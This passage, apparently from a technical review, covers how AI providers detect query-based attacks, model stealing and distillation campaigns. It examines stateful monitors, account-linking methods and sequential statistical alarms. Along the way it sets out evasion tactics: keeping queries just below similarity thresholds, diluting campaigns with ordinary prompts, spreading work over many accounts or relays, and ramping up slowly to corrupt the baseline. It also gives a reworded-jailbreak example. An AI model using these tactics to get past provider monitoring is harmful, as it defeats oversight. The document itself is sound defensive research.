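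Hashes are effectively random numbers, so the first 50 are like a random sample of the windows, but nearly identical images give nearly the same sample. Changing one value enough to survive the rounding alters at most 20 of the 3,053 windows and, on average, less than one of the 50 hashes in the fingerprint. The provider also adds a secret value before hashing, so the attacker can't work out which windows the fingerprint includes. With a lookup table, the provider can find stored images with matching hashes without scanning the whole store.

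Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks. It usually detected them within two to six queries, but the Boundary attack took up to about 40 on average. Blacklight flagged over 90% of the queries in every attack except Boundary, while the 2019 monitor flagged under 2% because it can flag at most one query in 51.

This wider coverage lets the provider reject individual queries instead of closing accounts, so switching accounts no longer helps the attacker. When attackers continued after being detected, none of their attacks succeeded against Blacklight, compared with 78–100% against the 2019 monitor.

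### The trade-off between attacks and innocent repetition

Raising τ, or lowering the number of hashes that must match, makes a monitor catch more attacks and flag more harmless queries. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved a limit on how well any such rule can do. They assume that the monitor turns image x into features H(x), and that distances between features roughly follow distances between images:

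K_L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

Let M be the average distance between two harmless images, and f the chance that their features lie within τ, which would cause a false alarm. Markov's inequality, a standard result about averages, then gives f ≥ 1 − K_U · M / τ, so τ can be at most K_U · M / (1 − f). The attacker adds random noise δ to an image. The monitor can detect the result only if the noise has a length of at most τ / K_L. Putting these together gives

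detection rate ≤ probability that ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) · M / (1 − f)

Allowing more false alarms raises this ceiling, and larger noise lowers the chance of staying under it. For ordinary attacks, however, the ceiling is high enough to allow nearly perfect detection without false alarms. Li, Shan and colleagues found that successive attack images were 20 to 380 times closer together than random ImageNet pairs, which makes the noise much smaller than M. The theorem restricts the monitor only if the attacker's variations are about as far apart as unrelated images.

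Hooda and colleagues tested the features used by Blacklight and by PIHA, a related system that hashes an image's coarse texture, on up to a million images. At every noise level, raising the detection rate also raised the false positive rate, and larger noise worsened this trade-off. Attackers can increase the noise somewhat. Chen and colleagues found that the NES attack still worked reasonably well with a sampling radius 64 times larger.

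The chance of an accidental match also grows with the size of the store, because f applies to one pair of images. If two unrelated queries match one time in a million, a new query compared with a million stored ones has a 63% chance of at least one accidental match, assuming matches are independent. A provider with a growing store must therefore tighten its threshold, require several matches or delete old records.

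Real traffic contains naturally similar queries, such as frames from the same video. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) submitted frames from 100 face videos as separate queries. Blacklight flagged 31.68% of these queries and PIHA flagged 23.66%. On three collections of separate colour photos, Blacklight's false positive rate was between 0.03% and 0.14%. The apparent error rate can therefore vary several hundredfold depending on the traffic used to set a threshold.

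### Looking at the whole run of queries

*Query Provenance Analysis* also introduces a method that examines how queries connect to each other. The monitor links each query to the most similar earlier one, if they are similar enough, and gives the link a weight equal to the share of matching hashes. It then adds up the weights in each connected group:

group score = w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …

Suppose an attacker sends 40 images, and each one after the first shares 30% of its hashes with an earlier one. A monitor that requires a 50% match flags none of them, but adding up the 39 overlaps gives the group a score of 11.7. Two harmless photos that happen to match by 30% have a group score of 0.3.

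A statistical test picks out groups of queries with unusually high scores, and a trained classifier then checks each group's shape. Attacks tend to produce many variations of one image, then move to a new image and produce many variations of that. Harmless queries form looser groups, and in one test 84% of them had no link at all.

The table shows Li, Zhang and colleagues' averages over several image collections and six attacks, with attack queries making up 1% of traffic. The adaptive attacks in the last row first measure how similar two queries can be without triggering the monitor, then keep their queries slightly less similar than that.

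| Result | Blacklight | PIHA | Query Provenance Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries detected | 71% | 77% | 96% |
| Precision | 77% | 81% | 98% |
| Harmless queries flagged | 0.77% | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Queries before first detection | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless video frames flagged | 31.68% | 23.66% | 0.23% |
| Adaptive attacks that succeeded | 77.63% | 87.72% | 4.08% |

Waiting for about 20 queries instead of five seems acceptable for most attacks, which need hundreds or thousands, but attacks that can succeed within ten queries sometimes escaped detection. The system also relied heavily on its trained classifier. Without it, the system flagged 5.29% of harmless queries in a separate test. The classifier was trained on examples of every attack type in the evaluation, so it may do worse against a new kind of attack.

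Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, also use the order of the model's outputs. They group similar queries under a fairly loose rule, then track the probability that the classifier assigns to one category across each group's queries. An attacker chooses each image in response to earlier answers, so these probabilities tend to drift. Stills from a fixed camera may look just as similar, but their probabilities mostly vary without a trend. To distinguish the two, the method uses the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical check of whether earlier values help predict later ones.

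Lee and colleagues tested the method on 100 attack sequences and 300 harmless ones, each with 50 queries. The harmless sequences were unrelated photos, noisy copies of a single picture and camera stills. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the method flagged every attack and no harmless sequences. Blacklight with its usual settings also caught every attack, but it flagged 197 of the 300 harmless sequences on CIFAR-10 and 190 on ImageNet. After the researchers tuned it to avoid false alarms, it flagged no harmless sequences but caught only 53 of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet.

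The results were worse when the researchers mixed attack queries into a large stream of harmless images. The false positive rate averaged 6% on ImageNet and reached 9% for one attack. This figure is hard to compare with others because the paper defines the rate both as the share of flagged queries that were harmless and as the share of harmless queries that the monitor flagged. A camera filming an approaching car would presumably also produce drifting probabilities, so checking the order of queries can't remove every false alarm.

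### Reading the classifier's own layers

*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) points out that someone copying a classifier can send a ready-made collection of varied images and can divide it among colluding users. A rule that looks for near-identical queries would therefore find little. PRADA, an early monitor for copying, instead checked whether the distances between a user's queries followed the bell curve expected from ordinary use. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, lists several later attacks that defeated PRADA.

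The same survey describes SeInspect, which uses the activations in the classifier's *penultimate layer*, the last layer before the output. Its developers found that a slightly altered image can look identical to the original but produce clearly different activations in this layer. Images outside the classifier's usual subject matter also produce unusual activations. SeInspect checks a recent batch of a user's queries and examines the user's whole history if the batch looks suspicious. Its developers report that, of eight copying attacks, it detected two more than earlier monitors did.

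SeInspect is the closest precedent for monitoring activations across queries because it uses both a query history and a hidden layer of the model under attack. DefenseNet uses every hidden layer but evaluates each image separately. Both systems protect image classifiers.

SeInspect's main finding is a problem for the nearest-neighbour rule, however. If a tiny change to an image moves its activations a long way, two queries from the same attack may be far apart in the hidden layer even though their pixels almost match. This sensitivity helps a monitor that compares a user's queries with normal traffic, but it makes near-duplicates harder to find. For this reason, Chen and colleagues trained their encoder to ignore small changes. A provider searching for neighbours among activations would probably need to train a similar encoder on top of them.

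### What carries over to language models

An adversarial image must, by definition, stay close to the original, but text has no such restriction. If a model refuses to answer "How do I open my neighbour's front door without a key?", the user could try "Write a scene in which a burglar explains each step of defeating a cylinder lock." The two requests share only the word "a", but useful answers to them would contain much the same instructions.

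Hashing short runs of words would therefore miss most rewordings, but it could still find a lightly edited template. Programmers first used this kind of fingerprint on text, to find plagiarism and spam. Li, Shan and colleagues left the use of Blacklight on language models for future work.

Activations could improve on text embeddings, the obvious alternative, in a few ways. A small embedding model may fail to capture the meaning of a request in a rare language or a simple code that the larger model under attack can interpret. Similar answers may also produce similar activations, although a provider could get some of that benefit by embedding the answers too.

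A provider could also compare only the parts of each activation that are relevant to misuse. A probe's weights or GAVEL's 23 cognitive elements would reduce each exchange to a few scores, and requests with different subjects but the same harmful purpose might then have similar scores. However, the monitor would ignore any purpose for which nobody had trained a score. It would be most likely to miss ordinary-looking requests sent to copy the model.

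A successful jailbreak might also be hard to match with the failed attempts before it. It changes the model's behaviour from refusal to compliance, so its activations in some layers may be far from theirs. Other layers may mostly reflect the subject of the queries, which stays the same. The layer that works best for a probe may therefore not be the best one for finding similar queries.

Harmless repetition is probably a bigger problem for language models than for image classifiers. Businesses build products on a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that their software sends with every user's request. Suppose this prompt has 500 tokens and each user's question has 20. Two requests with the same system prompt have identical activations for its whole length, because nothing that comes later can affect them. If the monitor averages over all 520 tokens, the distance between the requests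 is

‖v − v′‖ = (20 / 520) · ‖a − a′‖

where a and a′ are the average activations over the two questions alone. Two unrelated questions will look 26 times closer than they would without the shared text. Thousands of people using the same homework app could all appear to be near neighbours.

The monitor could leave out the system prompt and average activations only over the question or the answer, though those activations would still partly reflect the prompt. Leaving it out could also discard useful evidence, such as the fixed prompt in the Alibaba case.

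Templates and retries can also make innocent queries look like a campaign. A shop might request ten thousand product descriptions using the same instructions with a different item each time. A programmer might submit the same file thirty times while fixing a bug, and software often resends a request after a network failure. Someone whose innocent medical question was refused will reword it, just as an attacker would. A provider could count only similar earlier queries that a probe flagged or the model refused, which would exclude most of the shop's requests but not the medical question.

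The more elaborate image methods depend on assumptions that may not hold for text. Adding up links between queries works well when most harmless queries have none, but queries from a busy app that uses one template would form a huge group and could get the highest score. Following the order of outputs works only if the attacker adapts to earlier answers. Independent retries, which worked better than adaptive ones in the Gemini experiments, may show no drift.

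Khilar's monitor compared queries to language models by their text embeddings. Apparently no one has yet published a test of this method using a served model's own activations, although providers may have run one privately. A useful test would include rewordings of one refused request and unrelated questions from users of the same app. If activations work better than embeddings, the rewordings should be closer together when compared by activations, but the unrelated questions should not.

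## Linking accounts that belong to one campaign

Accounts run by the same operator can send dissimilar queries. Fifty accounts used to copy a model's mathematical ability can each send different problems, and the nearest-neighbour rule may find no match among them. To link these accounts, the provider has to compare everything each account sends and judge whether some accounts resemble each other more than unrelated accounts would. One published method does this for pairs of accounts, using an image classifier's hidden layers. Another uses text embeddings to search a whole population for an unusual group.

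### Comparing accounts in pairs

*FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that reads an image classifier's own activations. A genuine customer of a traffic-sign classifier mostly sends photos of traffic signs. Someone copying the classifier may also send unrelated photos, altered images or computer-generated ones, to learn how it responds to as many inputs as possible. *FDINET* and SeInspect both report that such images produce unusual activations.

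To measure the difference, the provider picks *anchor samples*, which are training images that the classifier recognises with high confidence. The researchers used 100 anchors per category for CIFAR-10 and 20 per category for traffic signs, faces and skin lesions. When the classifier assigns a new image x to a category, the monitor measures how far its activations are from those of each anchor in that category, at five layers:

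d(ℓ, j) = ‖h(ℓ, x) − h(ℓ, anchor j)‖, for layers ℓ = 1 to 5 and anchors j = 1 to K

With 100 anchors, this gives 500 distances for each query. A small neural network uses these distances to label the query normal or suspicious. The network is trained on the classifier's training images and a collection of outside images.

A single query's label is weak evidence, so the monitor combines the labels from an account's last 50 or 500 queries. It flags the account if the share of suspicious labels exceeds a threshold set three standard deviations above the average share for harmless queries. Across six copying attacks and four classifiers, this method detected at least 80% of attack batches of either size. The false positive rate was at most 4.1% with 50 queries and zero with 500.

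Attacks that used real photos were harder to detect on CIFAR-10, because some of the photos showed the classifier's usual subjects. When the researchers altered these images to bring their activations closer to normal, the detection rate for one such attack fell from 80% to 32%. Attackers could also hide by adding harmless queries, but they then needed 2.5 to 5.8 times as many queries in total.

The vote judges each account separately. To link accounts u and v, the monitor compares their distances with a *two-sample t-test*, a standard check for a difference between two averages:

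t = (m_u − m_v) / [s · √(1/n_u + 1/n_v)]

Here m is an account's average distance, n is its number of queries, and s is the standard deviation across both accounts. The test converts t into a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least this large if the true averages were equal. The monitor links the accounts if p is above 0.05. The formula applies to single numbers, but Yao and colleagues don't explain how they use it on lists of up to 500 distances.

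The method was tested in a simulation with 100 accounts, each sending 50,000 queries. Between 2 and 20 of the accounts colluded. The monitor first removed the accounts classified as harmless by the vote, then compared the rest in pairs. The reported accuracy was above 91% for all six attacks.

### Checking the 91% figure

The linking rule uses the t-test in an unusual way. A high p-value means that the data don't show a difference between two accounts, which can happen because the accounts are alike or because there is too little data. If both accounts sent n queries, the rule links them whenever their averages differ by less than about

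1.96 · s · √(2/n)

For 50,000 queries, that threshold is 0.012 standard deviations, so the rule links only accounts with almost identical averages. For 33 queries, the weekly number from each colluding account in Khilar's study, it is 0.48 standard deviations, which many pairs of honest accounts would probably meet. The rule is therefore more likely to link two accounts when the provider has fewer queries from them.

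The simulation avoids this problem by giving every account 50,000 queries, as many as the researchers used for an entire attack from one account. It doesn't test what happens when adversaries spread their work over many accounts so that each can send few queries. An *equivalence test* would be safer, because the provider would choose a margin in advance and link two accounts only if the data showed that their difference was smaller than the margin. Accounts with too few queries to show this would not be linked.

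The meaning of the 91% accuracy figure is also unclear. A hundred accounts form 4,950 pairs, and 20 colluders form 190 of them. A monitor that never linked any accounts would therefore classify 96.2% of pairs correctly, or 99.98% if there were only two colluders. If the 91% covers all pairs, the method could be less accurate than that monitor.

An accuracy of 91% over all pairs would also mean about 445 errors. The monitor could miss at most 190 colluding pairs, so at least 255 of the errors would be false links. So many false links are hard to reconcile with the vote's false positive rate of zero, since the vote should have removed almost all the honest accounts before the pairwise test.

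The accuracy formula suggests a different reading, because it counts pairs among N accounts, and elsewhere the paper uses N for the number of colluding accounts and M for the total. If only colluding pairs count, the figure is a detection rate. A value in the low nineties would then be plausible, because a test with a 0.05 threshold separates about 5% of pairs even when their true averages are equal. However, a monitor that linked every account to every other would score 100%. The figure doesn't establish how often the method links honest accounts under either reading.

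One result suggests that false links could be common. The method had trouble separating two of the six attacks because both took their images from the same public collection. A link therefore shows that two accounts send similar material, but does not establish that one person runs both. For example, two students who downloaded the same dataset could be linked.

Comparing every pair of accounts also takes a lot of computation at scale, since 100,000 accounts form about five billion pairs. Yao and colleagues leave language models to future work, and the method may not transfer easily to them. A traffic-sign classifier has a narrow range of normal inputs, so unrelated photos stand out. But a language model is supposed to answer almost anything, so a maths problem sent by someone trying to copy the model can be as ordinary as one sent by a student.

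### Searching a whole population

Khilar's monitor looks for any group of accounts whose queries are jointly unusual for a given week. Nobody has to specify which accounts to compare or how many belong to the campaign. The monitor first summarises what each account wrote about during that week.

A small embedding model called MiniLM turns each query into a vector v. The monitor picks a random vector ω and represents the query as an arrow of length 1, pointing at the angle ω · v. It then adds up the arrows for all the account's queries:

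ρ(ω) = Σ (cos(ω · v), sin(ω · v))

Queries on one topic have similar vectors, so their arrows point in similar directions and add up to a long one. Three arrows of length 1 at 10°, 20° and 30° add up to an arrow of length 2.97, whereas arrows at 10°, 130° and 250° cancel out. Repeating this with 300 random vectors gives a *topic fingerprint* of the account.

Some topics are popular with everyone, so the monitor subtracts what it would expect from ordinary traffic. It uses the previous four weeks to calculate μ, the average contribution of one query. For an account with n queries, the deviation from ordinary traffic is

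y = W · (ρ − n · μ) / √n

where W rescales the result so that ordinary variation is equally large in every direction. If a tenth of all queries concern school essays, an account that sends a tenth of its queries on that topic has no unusual interest in essays. The random part of a sum of n queries grows like √n, so dividing by √n makes busy and quiet accounts comparable.

The monitor then builds a matrix with an entry for every pair of accounts. The entry for accounts a and b is y_a · y_b, which is large and positive if both deviate strongly from ordinary traffic in the same direction. The matrix's *top eigenvector* gives each account a weight, which is largest for the accounts that contribute most to the strongest shared pattern. The suspect group is the smallest set of accounts that carries half the total weight.

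This works badly if one honest account has very narrow interests. Suppose a chemistry student has the deviation (0, 6), while three colluders each have (2, 0). The student's entry with itself is 36. Each colluder's entries with itself and the other two are all 4, so the group's total strength is 12, and the monitor picks the student. If the colluders replace half their queries with ordinary ones, their deviations shrink to (1, 0) and the group's strength falls to 3.

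Khilar's remedy is *hollowing*, which removes each account's entry with itself and compares only directions:

R(a, b) = (y_a · y_b) / (‖y_a‖ · ‖y_b‖) for a ≠ b, and R(a, a) = 0

The monitor first subtracts the average deviation of all accounts, so that a topic in the week's news doesn't make everyone look connected. If we skip that step in the example, the student's strength becomes 0 and the colluders' becomes 2, with or without the added queries. Real accounts also vary at random, so mixing in ordinary queries still makes a campaign harder to find, though much less than before.

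Finally, the monitor scores the suspect group by comparing how concentrated its queries are at a broad scale and at a fine one. A group that shares a topic without sending near-duplicates scores high. The monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds the 99th percentile of scores from earlier weeks. Khilar warns against simulating normal weeks by shuffling accounts or queries, because shuffling breaks up the groups of honest users that the monitor should avoid flagging.

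### Results on 17 later weeks

Khilar developed the monitor on WildChat conversations from April 2023 to April 2024, then fixed the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks, because trying many designs on the same data tends to make results look better than they are. The data identify accounts only by a scrambled IP address, so several people who share a connection may count as one account.

The experiment replaced 50 accounts with colluders and counted a detection only if removing the colluders made the alarm disappear. The table compares the hollowed monitor, the most robust in the study, with the version without hollowing.

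| Activity added to the week | Alarm with hollowing | Alarm without hollowing |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign using a bulk maths dataset | 100% | 86% |
| The same, half mixed with ordinary prompts | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign closely imitating ordinary use | 4% | 0% |
| Honest maths test from ten accounts | 100% | 87% |
| Honest maths test from three accounts | 34% | 88% |
| None (false alarms) | 1.9% | 1.8% |

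The 57% seems to depend heavily on the setup. It rose to 89% with a different embedding model and to 96% when the monitor examined all of a week's active accounts together instead of smaller samples. The false positive rates are also uncertain, because repeated samples from one week are not independent and all the false alarms came from two or three of the 17 weeks.

The monitor flags only some of a campaign's accounts. In the development data, the monitor without hollowing flagged almost only colluders, but it found just 12–31% of them. The hollowed monitor flagged about half of them in the later weeks. An investigator would have good leads but would still need to find the remaining accounts.

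The campaign that imitated ordinary use escaped detection but collected less useful material. To measure this, Khilar trained a small language model on the answers that each campaign would have obtained. The model initially solved 3.5% of a set of school maths problems. After 3,000 queries, the bulk campaign's answers raised this by 10.4 percentage points and the imitation campaign's by 2.2. Among the campaigns that escaped every detector, the largest gain was 4.4 points, 42% of the bulk campaign's gain.

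These gains come from one small model tested on 400 problems, so 4.4 points is only about 18 problems. Another student model, which already had the skill, gained about as much from 100 maths questions as from 900, and mixing in ordinary prompts did no measurable harm. A laboratory that already has a capable model might therefore lose little by hiding its campaign among ordinary prompts.

### Honest groups set the limit

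A monitor that searches for the most unusual group of accounts will find one every week, even when there is no campaign. A campaign triggers an alarm only if it scores higher than honest groups normally do, which makes coordination among honest users the main obstacle.

Khilar proves a simple version of this limit. Suppose an honest group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks. If the monitor detects the campaign with probability D, it also raises an alarm with probability D when the honest group is present. False alarms from this group alone then occur in a share π · D of weeks. If the provider allows a false alarm rate of α, it follows that

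π · D ≤ α, so D ≤ α / π

If α = 1% and an honest lookalike appears in one week out of five, the monitor can detect the campaign at most 5% of the time. A better algorithm can't raise this limit using the same information. The provider needs a signal that differs between the campaign and the honest group.

The maths tests in the table show how close the two can be. The monitor detects groups of accounts that concentrate on a topic rare in ordinary traffic, whatever their reason. Khilar originally expected it to recognise machine-written questions, but in one development experiment, the version without hollowing caught 94% of campaigns that used human-written questions and 79% of those that used machine-written ones. Tests that covered many subjects caused alarms only 2–7% of the time, so the problem is worst for narrow tests.

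Coordination among honest accounts also changes over time. Khilar measured it by comparing the strongest shared pattern in a real week with the strongest one left after shuffling queries between accounts. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks, barely more than chance, but 2.22 in the later weeks. Nobody has published this measurement for a commercial provider's traffic. Companies send many templated requests through an API, so the ratio there could be much higher than in WildChat's consumer chats.

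### Small campaigns in large populations

The colluders in these experiments made up 14–50% of the accounts examined. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms near the intended 1%. By that standard, a campaign with 3,500 accounts, like Alibaba's at its peak, would be too small to detect reliably if the provider examined more than 140,000 accounts together.

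Random noise was not the main reason for the failure. For a group of K colluders to stand out from noise among A accounts, theory requires their average correlation to be more than about

√(A / r) / K

where r is the number of values left in each fingerprint after rescaling. For 50 colluders among 10,000 accounts, with r = 600, the required correlation is 0.08. The bulk maths campaign had a correlation of 0.61, but three patterns among honest accounts were stronger. The monitor examined only the strongest pattern and so picked the wrong accounts. When Khilar gave the scoring step the true list of colluders, their score was above the alarm threshold at every population size.

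One remedy is to check more than one pattern. Checking up to 20 found 93–100% of bulk campaigns in populations of up to 10,000, but only with thresholds that Khilar set using the test data. With thresholds set in advance, about 5% of harmless samples caused an alarm. Each additional pattern gives honest users another chance to score high, so the threshold has to rise. In the 17 later weeks, this version caught none of the campaigns in which half the prompts were ordinary.

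Dividing accounts into smaller sets doesn't help if it separates the colluders. With one colluder per set, every detector failed in all 352 tests. The provider would need a clue, such as shared payment details or a common network, to group the colluding accounts together.

### A campaign that is already in the history

The monitor learns what is normal from earlier weeks, so a campaign that was active in those weeks becomes part of the baseline. When Khilar simulated a campaign that grew steadily over eight weeks before reaching full size, the hollowed monitor's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the rate for the version that checks up to 20 patterns fell from 89% to zero.

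Keeping a longer history barely helps. The threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores, so if the campaign was present in more than 1% of past weeks and scored higher than honest groups, its own scores set the threshold. For a campaign present for eight weeks to make up only 1% of the history, the history would have to cover about 15 years.

A provider could keep an old copy of the history that no recent campaign can have affected. In a development experiment, this raised the detection rate of the version without hollowing from 12% to 44%, still far below the 95% for a campaign that started suddenly. False alarms rose to 5.2%, because the old copy didn't reflect changes in what honest users asked about. A provider that starts monitoring now would also have to find data free of campaigns first. Anthropic attributes traffic to Chinese laboratories in every month from March to July 2026,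 so recent logs may already contain campaigns.

### Relays

Relays may defeat any monitor that uses only queries, because their accounts can send the same mixture of topics as honest accounts. If honest accounts send this mixture every week, π is 1 in the formula above, and the detection rate can't exceed the false alarm rate. Khilar didn't simulate a relay and calls doing so the most important remaining experiment.

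The closest experiment spread random real prompts over the colluding accounts. The hollowed monitor caught none of these campaigns at its normal threshold, but it tended to score them higher than harmless traffic, with an AUROC of 0.88. This is partly because random prompts from many people reflect less consistent interests than one person's prompts do. Khilar treats this as a flaw in the experiment, but a real relay that puts many customers through one account might show the same inconsistency. A provider could look for it, although an office whose staff share one account would look similar.

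The relays that Anthropic describes also differ from ordinary traffic in their content. DeepSeek allegedly forwarded requests only from selected customers who used its models through certain third-party coding tools, so those requests would have their own mix of topics. Both DeepSeek and Moonshot also allegedly sent separate requests to recover Claude's hidden reasoning from earlier exchanges, which no ordinary customer would have written. A monitor might detect these extra requests even if it couldn't recognise the forwarded ones. An operator that only resold access and saved the answers wouldn't need to send extra requests.

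### What changes if the vectors come from the model itself

All of Khilar's WildChat results use text embeddings from MiniLM or E5-small-v2, which is derived from MiniLM, rather than the served model's own activations. These results show how well a search for groups can work, but they are not evidence that activations would improve it.

To adapt the method to activations, a provider could replace each query's embedding with a vector made from the query's activations, such as their average at one layer, and keep the other steps. The choice of vector could matter a lot, since even switching between two related embedding models made a large difference for mixed campaigns.

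Khilar's preprint includes a smaller experiment with a model's own activations, but the model is an image classifier. The monitor used activations from the classifier's penultimate layer to search for 20 colluders among 100 accounts. It caught every campaign when the simulated honest users acted independently, but none when each sample contained about one tight group of ten honest accounts. These honest groups were several times more concentrated in the classifier's activations than the attacks were, so the monitor's search for concentration found them first.

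A second version looked for images on which the classifier had low confidence, since an attacker learns more from those. It still caught 79–100% of the campaigns when one honest group was present, but it too failed when there were more. For language models, this suggests looking for activations related to copying, such as those produced by requests meant to draw out the model's reasoning. Activations that mainly reflect the topic would probably raise the same false alarms as embeddings.

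Some false alarms would remain, because an honest test and a distillation campaign with the same questions and answers produce the same activations. To tell them apart, the provider would have to learn who the customer was or what the customer did with the answers.

### How providers link accounts

Providers have disclosed little about how they link accounts. In February, Anthropic wrote that it had built "behavioral fingerprinting systems" and tools for detecting coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. It didn't explain what these systems measure or how often they wrongly link honest customers' accounts.

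Besides network and payment data, a provider can look at how accounts react to events. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Many honest customers also try a new model on its first day, so this would be weak evidence by itself. The evidence is stronger when the same accounts have shifted their traffic together several times, or when their activity matches one company's plans. Anthropic compared the timing of the MiniMax traffic with MiniMax's public product roadmap.

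Shared infrastructure can link accounts whose content has nothing in common. Anthropic's September report describes an account that someone used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox. The company found that the account's operator logged in through proxies also used by a group of accounts it had already banned. The account was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The link helped find the reseller but did not show whether those customers were working together.

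Anthropic also found Moonshot's February campaign harder to recognise as one operation because it used several types of account. The reseller networks spread traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, so a provider may not have all of a campaign's queries in one place. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with cloud providers and other AI laboratories.

Query analysis might work best after account data has produced the first links. In one of Khilar's experiments, the provider already knew 30% of a campaign's 50 colluders. Adding the 50 accounts whose queries correlated most with theirs raised that to 96–100%, in populations of 2,500 to 10,000. This is much better than searching without any known accounts, but the experiment assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size. If none of the 50 added accounts was already known, at least 15 of them were honest,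 so the provider would have to check the added accounts before banning anyone.

A provider can also test a suspected link by slowing down the suspected group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether other accounts become busier at those times. Because the weeks are random, an attacker can't prepare for them, and changes in ordinary traffic are unlikely to match the schedule. In Khilar's simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work to accounts outside the suspected group. But it took twelve weeks and slowed down any honest customers in the group. It also raised a false alarm in 82–98% of runs for an honest team whose software switched to another account when one became slow.

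## Deciding when to raise an alarm, and how often it is false

A probe's flag on one exchange is usually too little evidence to justify acting against the sender. A provider can combine the flags from an account's whole history, or from a group of linked accounts, and act once the combined evidence is strong. The strength of that evidence depends on how often honest customers trigger the same probe and how rare campaigns are.

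### Adding up weak evidence

An account's scores can be combined using a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing these flags if the account belongs to a campaign, divided by the probability of seeing them if the account is ordinary. This ratio grows with the evidence, while an average ignores how much evidence there is. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) points out that a weighted average can never exceed the highest score in it, so twenty moderately suspicious messages count no more than one.

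Assume that a probe flags 2% of ordinary exchanges and 10% of campaign exchanges. A flag is then five times as likely to come from a campaign exchange as from an ordinary one, and an unflagged exchange is 0.90 / 0.98, or about 0.92, times as likely. If the exchanges are independent, these factors multiply. For k flags in n exchanges,

LR = 5^k · (0.90 / 0.98)^(n − k)

One flag outweighs about 19 unflagged exchanges. Ten flags in 100 exchanges give a likelihood ratio of about 4,600.

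Hostile accounts are rare, so an account with 10 flags in 100 exchanges may well be harmless. If 1 account in 10,000 is hostile, the odds before seeing any flags are 1 to 9,999. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, here about 4,600, which gives odds of 0.46, or a probability of about 31% that the account is hostile. With 20 flags in 200 exchanges, the proportion is the same, but the likelihood ratio is about 21 million and the probability is over 99.9%.

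The right response depends on the cost of a mistake. Let c be the damage from acting against an honest account and b the benefit of acting against a hostile one. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of hostility p satisfies

p > c / (c + b)

If closing an innocent account does nine times as much damage as closing a hostile one prevents, the provider should close an account only when the probability that it is hostile, p, is above 90%. An unnecessary review of an account's history does much less damage, so a p of 31% could easily justify one.

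### Testing after every exchange

The provider doesn't know in advance how many exchanges it will need. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test*, which updates the likelihood ratio after every observation and compares it with two limits:

- LR ≥ U: raise an alarm
- LR ≤ L: clear the account
- otherwise: wait for another exchange

The limits U = (1 − β) / α and L = β / (1 − α) give a false alarm rate of about α and a miss rate of about β. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, a standard result that *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) restates.

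Checking after every exchange might seem to give an honest account endless chances to trigger an alarm. It doesn't, because the average likelihood ratio of ordinary accounts never grows. In the example, the next exchange multiplies it on average by

0.02 · 5 + 0.98 · (0.90 / 0.98) = 1

If more than 1/U of ordinary accounts reached the upper limit U, they alone would push the average above its maximum of 1. So at most 1/U of ordinary accounts ever trigger an alarm, however often the provider checks.

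With U set at 1 million, an account that reaches the limit has about a 99% probability of being hostile. A campaign account needs about 160 exchanges on average to reach it. That would take under five hours at the peak rate in the Alibaba case, 850 exchanges a day, and almost four weeks at the Moonshot relay's rate of six a day. The Moonshot estimate assumes that the probe flags relayed requests more often than ordinary ones, which it may not.

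Accounts in the July campaign against OpenAI sent only about four requests each. Even if a probe flagged all four, the likelihood ratio would be 625 and the probability that the account was hostile would be about 6%. To raise an alarm, the provider would have to pool about 40 such accounts, so the alarm would be only as reliable as the links between them. If the provider tried many groupings and tested the most suspicious one, the 1/U limit would no longer hold.

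The example also assumes that the provider knows how often a probe flags campaign exchanges. If the true rate were 5% instead of 10%, the gains from flags and the losses from unflagged exchanges would almost cancel, so the evidence would hardly grow. To remedy this, the provider can compute the likelihood ratio for many possible rates and average the results, as *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes. The 1/U limit still holds, because none of the ratios grows on average for an ordinary account.

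### Accounts that change hands

An account may also be used honestly for months before someone steals or buys it. A provider that clears the account early will miss the change. If the provider instead keeps multiplying the likelihood ratio with each exchange, 1,000 ordinary exchanges push it so low that the new owner can send about 600 campaign exchanges before the ratio returns to 1.

*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, solves this by adding logarithms and never letting the total fall below zero:

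G(t) = max(0, G(t − 1) + log LR(t))

Here LR(t) is the factor from exchange t alone, and the alarm sounds when G reaches log U. However, an honest account now gets a new chance of a false alarm each time its G returns to zero. On average, at least U exchanges pass between false alarms. If U is 1 million and the monitor checks 10 million exchanges a day, that allows up to ten false alarms a day on average.

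*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to a language model's activations, but only within single conversations. At each turn, the system reads layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and a small neural network converts the activations into a risk score. The system takes the log-odds of each score, subtracts a baseline typical of harmless conversations, and adds the result to a running total. When the total is high but still below the alarm threshold, a second small network predicts how the activations would change if the next few messages were attacks, and how they would change if the messages were harmless. If the two predictions differ greatly, the system raises an early alarm.

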